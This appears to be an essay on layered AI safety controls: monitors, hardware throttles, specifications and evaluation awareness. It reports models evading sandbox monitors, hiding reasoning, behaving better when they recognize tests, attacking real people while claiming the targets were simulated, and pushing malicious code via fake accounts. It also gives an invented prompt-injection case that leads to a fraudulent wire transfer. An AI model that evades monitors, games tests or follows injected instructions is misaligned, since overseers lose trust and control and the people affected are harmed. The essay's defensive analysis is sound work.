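After the attacks of September 2001, US authorities sent more guards to nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons:

- **Common-mode error:** one failure can defeat the whole force. An additional guard may be an accomplice of the thieves, for example. If each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being an accomplice, the chance of having at least one is 1% with ten guards and 4.9% with fifty.
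- **Social shirking:** guards may pay less attention because they expect others to do the work.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected may take more risks.

Extra checks can cause problems in computer systems too. A monitor is another program for attackers to exploit, and it has access to whatever it monitors. Many products that inspected encrypted web traffic made connections less secure. Programmers at M.I.T. relied on the network's checksums and left out their own.

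In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple guard force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode errors could make additional guards counterproductive, and shirking made this effect worse. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but don't show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Likewise, a new software monitor is worth adding if it prevents more harm than its own flaws and privileges create.

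### Separate monitors add rules, not information

Schneider proved that monitors used together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so an action goes ahead only if every monitor allows it. This lets designers divide a complicated policy into simple rules and give each rule its own monitor. The invoice agent could have one monitor for approved suppliers and another for the daily spending limit.

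But some rules don't divide this way. Suppose paper costs $60 a box and the company normally orders 10 or 20 boxes, so a correct invoice is for $600 or $1,200. One check receives only the invoice amount, and another receives only the number of boxes delivered. To let all correct payments through, the first check has to accept both amounts and the second has to accept both quantities. Together they will also accept a $1,200 invoice for 10 boxes, an overcharge that a single check with both numbers would catch.

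More monitors of the same kind don't help, because none of them compares the amount with the delivery. The layers have to share information.

### A detector high in the stack and a brake at the bottom

Layers can share a conclusion as well as raw data. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes monitoring that triggers automated safeguards or human review. Ma and Forzani's throttle could be one of those safeguards. A complete path might work as follows:

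1. A monitor reads an agent's tool calls and concludes that the agent is trying to escape from its sandbox.
2. The monitor alerts an authority, which could be a person or an automated service.
3. The authority sends the chip a signed command to slow down.
4. The chip verifies the signature and restricts its own memory system.

The monitor can recognize some harmful behaviour because it has information about the agent's actions that the chip lacks. The chip adds a control that the agent's software can't reach, so the combination can also resist tampering. This arrangement still depends on the detector, the delivery of the command, and whoever holds the signing key.

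The detector is a serious weakness. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. AISI's recent tests support this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

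In one of these tests, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A brake triggered by this monitor would not have engaged during those escapes.

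AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, which helped limit undetected escapes to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

The command also has to reach the chip. Ma and Forzani expect that a model or a hostile person may try to block it, and a signature prevents forgery but not blocking. A safer design would let the chip run at full speed only while it received fresh, signed permission, much like the operating licences proposed for AI chips. If each permission lasted ten minutes, whoever blocked the messages would gain at most ten minutes at full speed. But a network fault could slow every chip that depended on the messages.

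The holder of the signing key needs a reason to use it and must not abuse it. An AI company might hesitate to slow a profitable product, while customers abroad might refuse chips that a foreign government could slow. Requiring signatures from two of three organizations would reduce the risk from a stolen key. If each organization had an independent 1% chance of having its key stolen, the chance of two or more being stolen would be about 0.03%. If all three used the same key-storage software, a single flaw in it would remove most of that benefit.

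Connecting layers to one detector also makes them less independent. If the chip, the sandbox and the payment tool all depend on the same alarm, none of them will respond to an attack the detector misses. Designers can limit the damage by keeping some fixed rules that don't need an alarm, such as a daily spending limit.

For the invoice agent, holding a payment when the warehouse has no record of the delivery works better than a slowdown, because the agent's payment orders are too short for a slowdown to matter.

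### One specification behind every layer

Layers that fail in different ways can still enforce the same mistaken rule. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that a failure in the specification, the written statement of what a system should and shouldn't do, spreads to everything that relies on it. The specification defines what monitors should flag, what permission systems should grant, and what evaluators should count as a failure.

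In one invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant prepares briefings for clients. The assistant can read news and client records, but can only draft emails for a manager to review. After four months without trouble, an attacker publishes a news item with a hidden instruction to recommend a wire transfer. The assistant puts the recommendation in a draft. The busy manager sends it with minor edits, and the money is gone before the daily compliance review.

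The firm had logs, restricted permissions and human review. According to Kumar and Jha, it lacked a rule that information from news sources may be used to write a summary but not to recommend action. Such a rule would have helped, but it is easier to write after the fraud than before. To enforce it, a program would also need a reliable way to recognize a recommendation. The manager could have stopped this email without a new rule by asking why the client should send the money.

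Kumar and Jha are developing a prototype in which one specification controls enforcement, evaluation and the escalation of problems to people. This would prevent the layers from applying conflicting rules, but an omission in the specification would affect all of them.

Comparing separately written specifications could expose some omissions. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that compared two independently written specifications before programming began. In another, the same person wrote three specifications in different languages, which Knight and Leveson considered independent only in syntax. For the invoice agent, the accounts department and an outside auditor could each write the payment rules and then compare them, though both might overlook the same kind of fraud.

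### Models that recognize tests

Developers use tests to judge a model's training, set monitor thresholds and estimate how many harmful actions the remaining layers will have to stop. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, all three may be too optimistic at once.

According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that internal readings from Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

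A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs in a test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it, 53% with it). The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the added line would have underestimated its shortcut rate without the line by a factor of about five.

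These findings also affect the case for bumpers in Anthropic's plan, which was that a model would find it very hard to evade all of them. It would have to tell real opportunities from tests, keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, and do this without much more unwritten reasoning than models could do at the time. Recent models have made progress on all three. 凤凰网 reports that they are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI tells them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

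This shows how several layers can weaken together as models become more capable, but it is not evidence that a current model can evade every bumper. The plan also includes methods that examine a model's internal representations.

Better test results have therefore become harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. Possible explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being tested.

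A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might accept the false claim that nobody real is involved, and so make the same mistake as the agent.

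AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. The monitoring may still be less reliable if a model gives misleading reasons for its actions. A block on outside connections does not rely on those reasons, so it can protect people outside the test even when the model and the monitor both treat those people as simulated.
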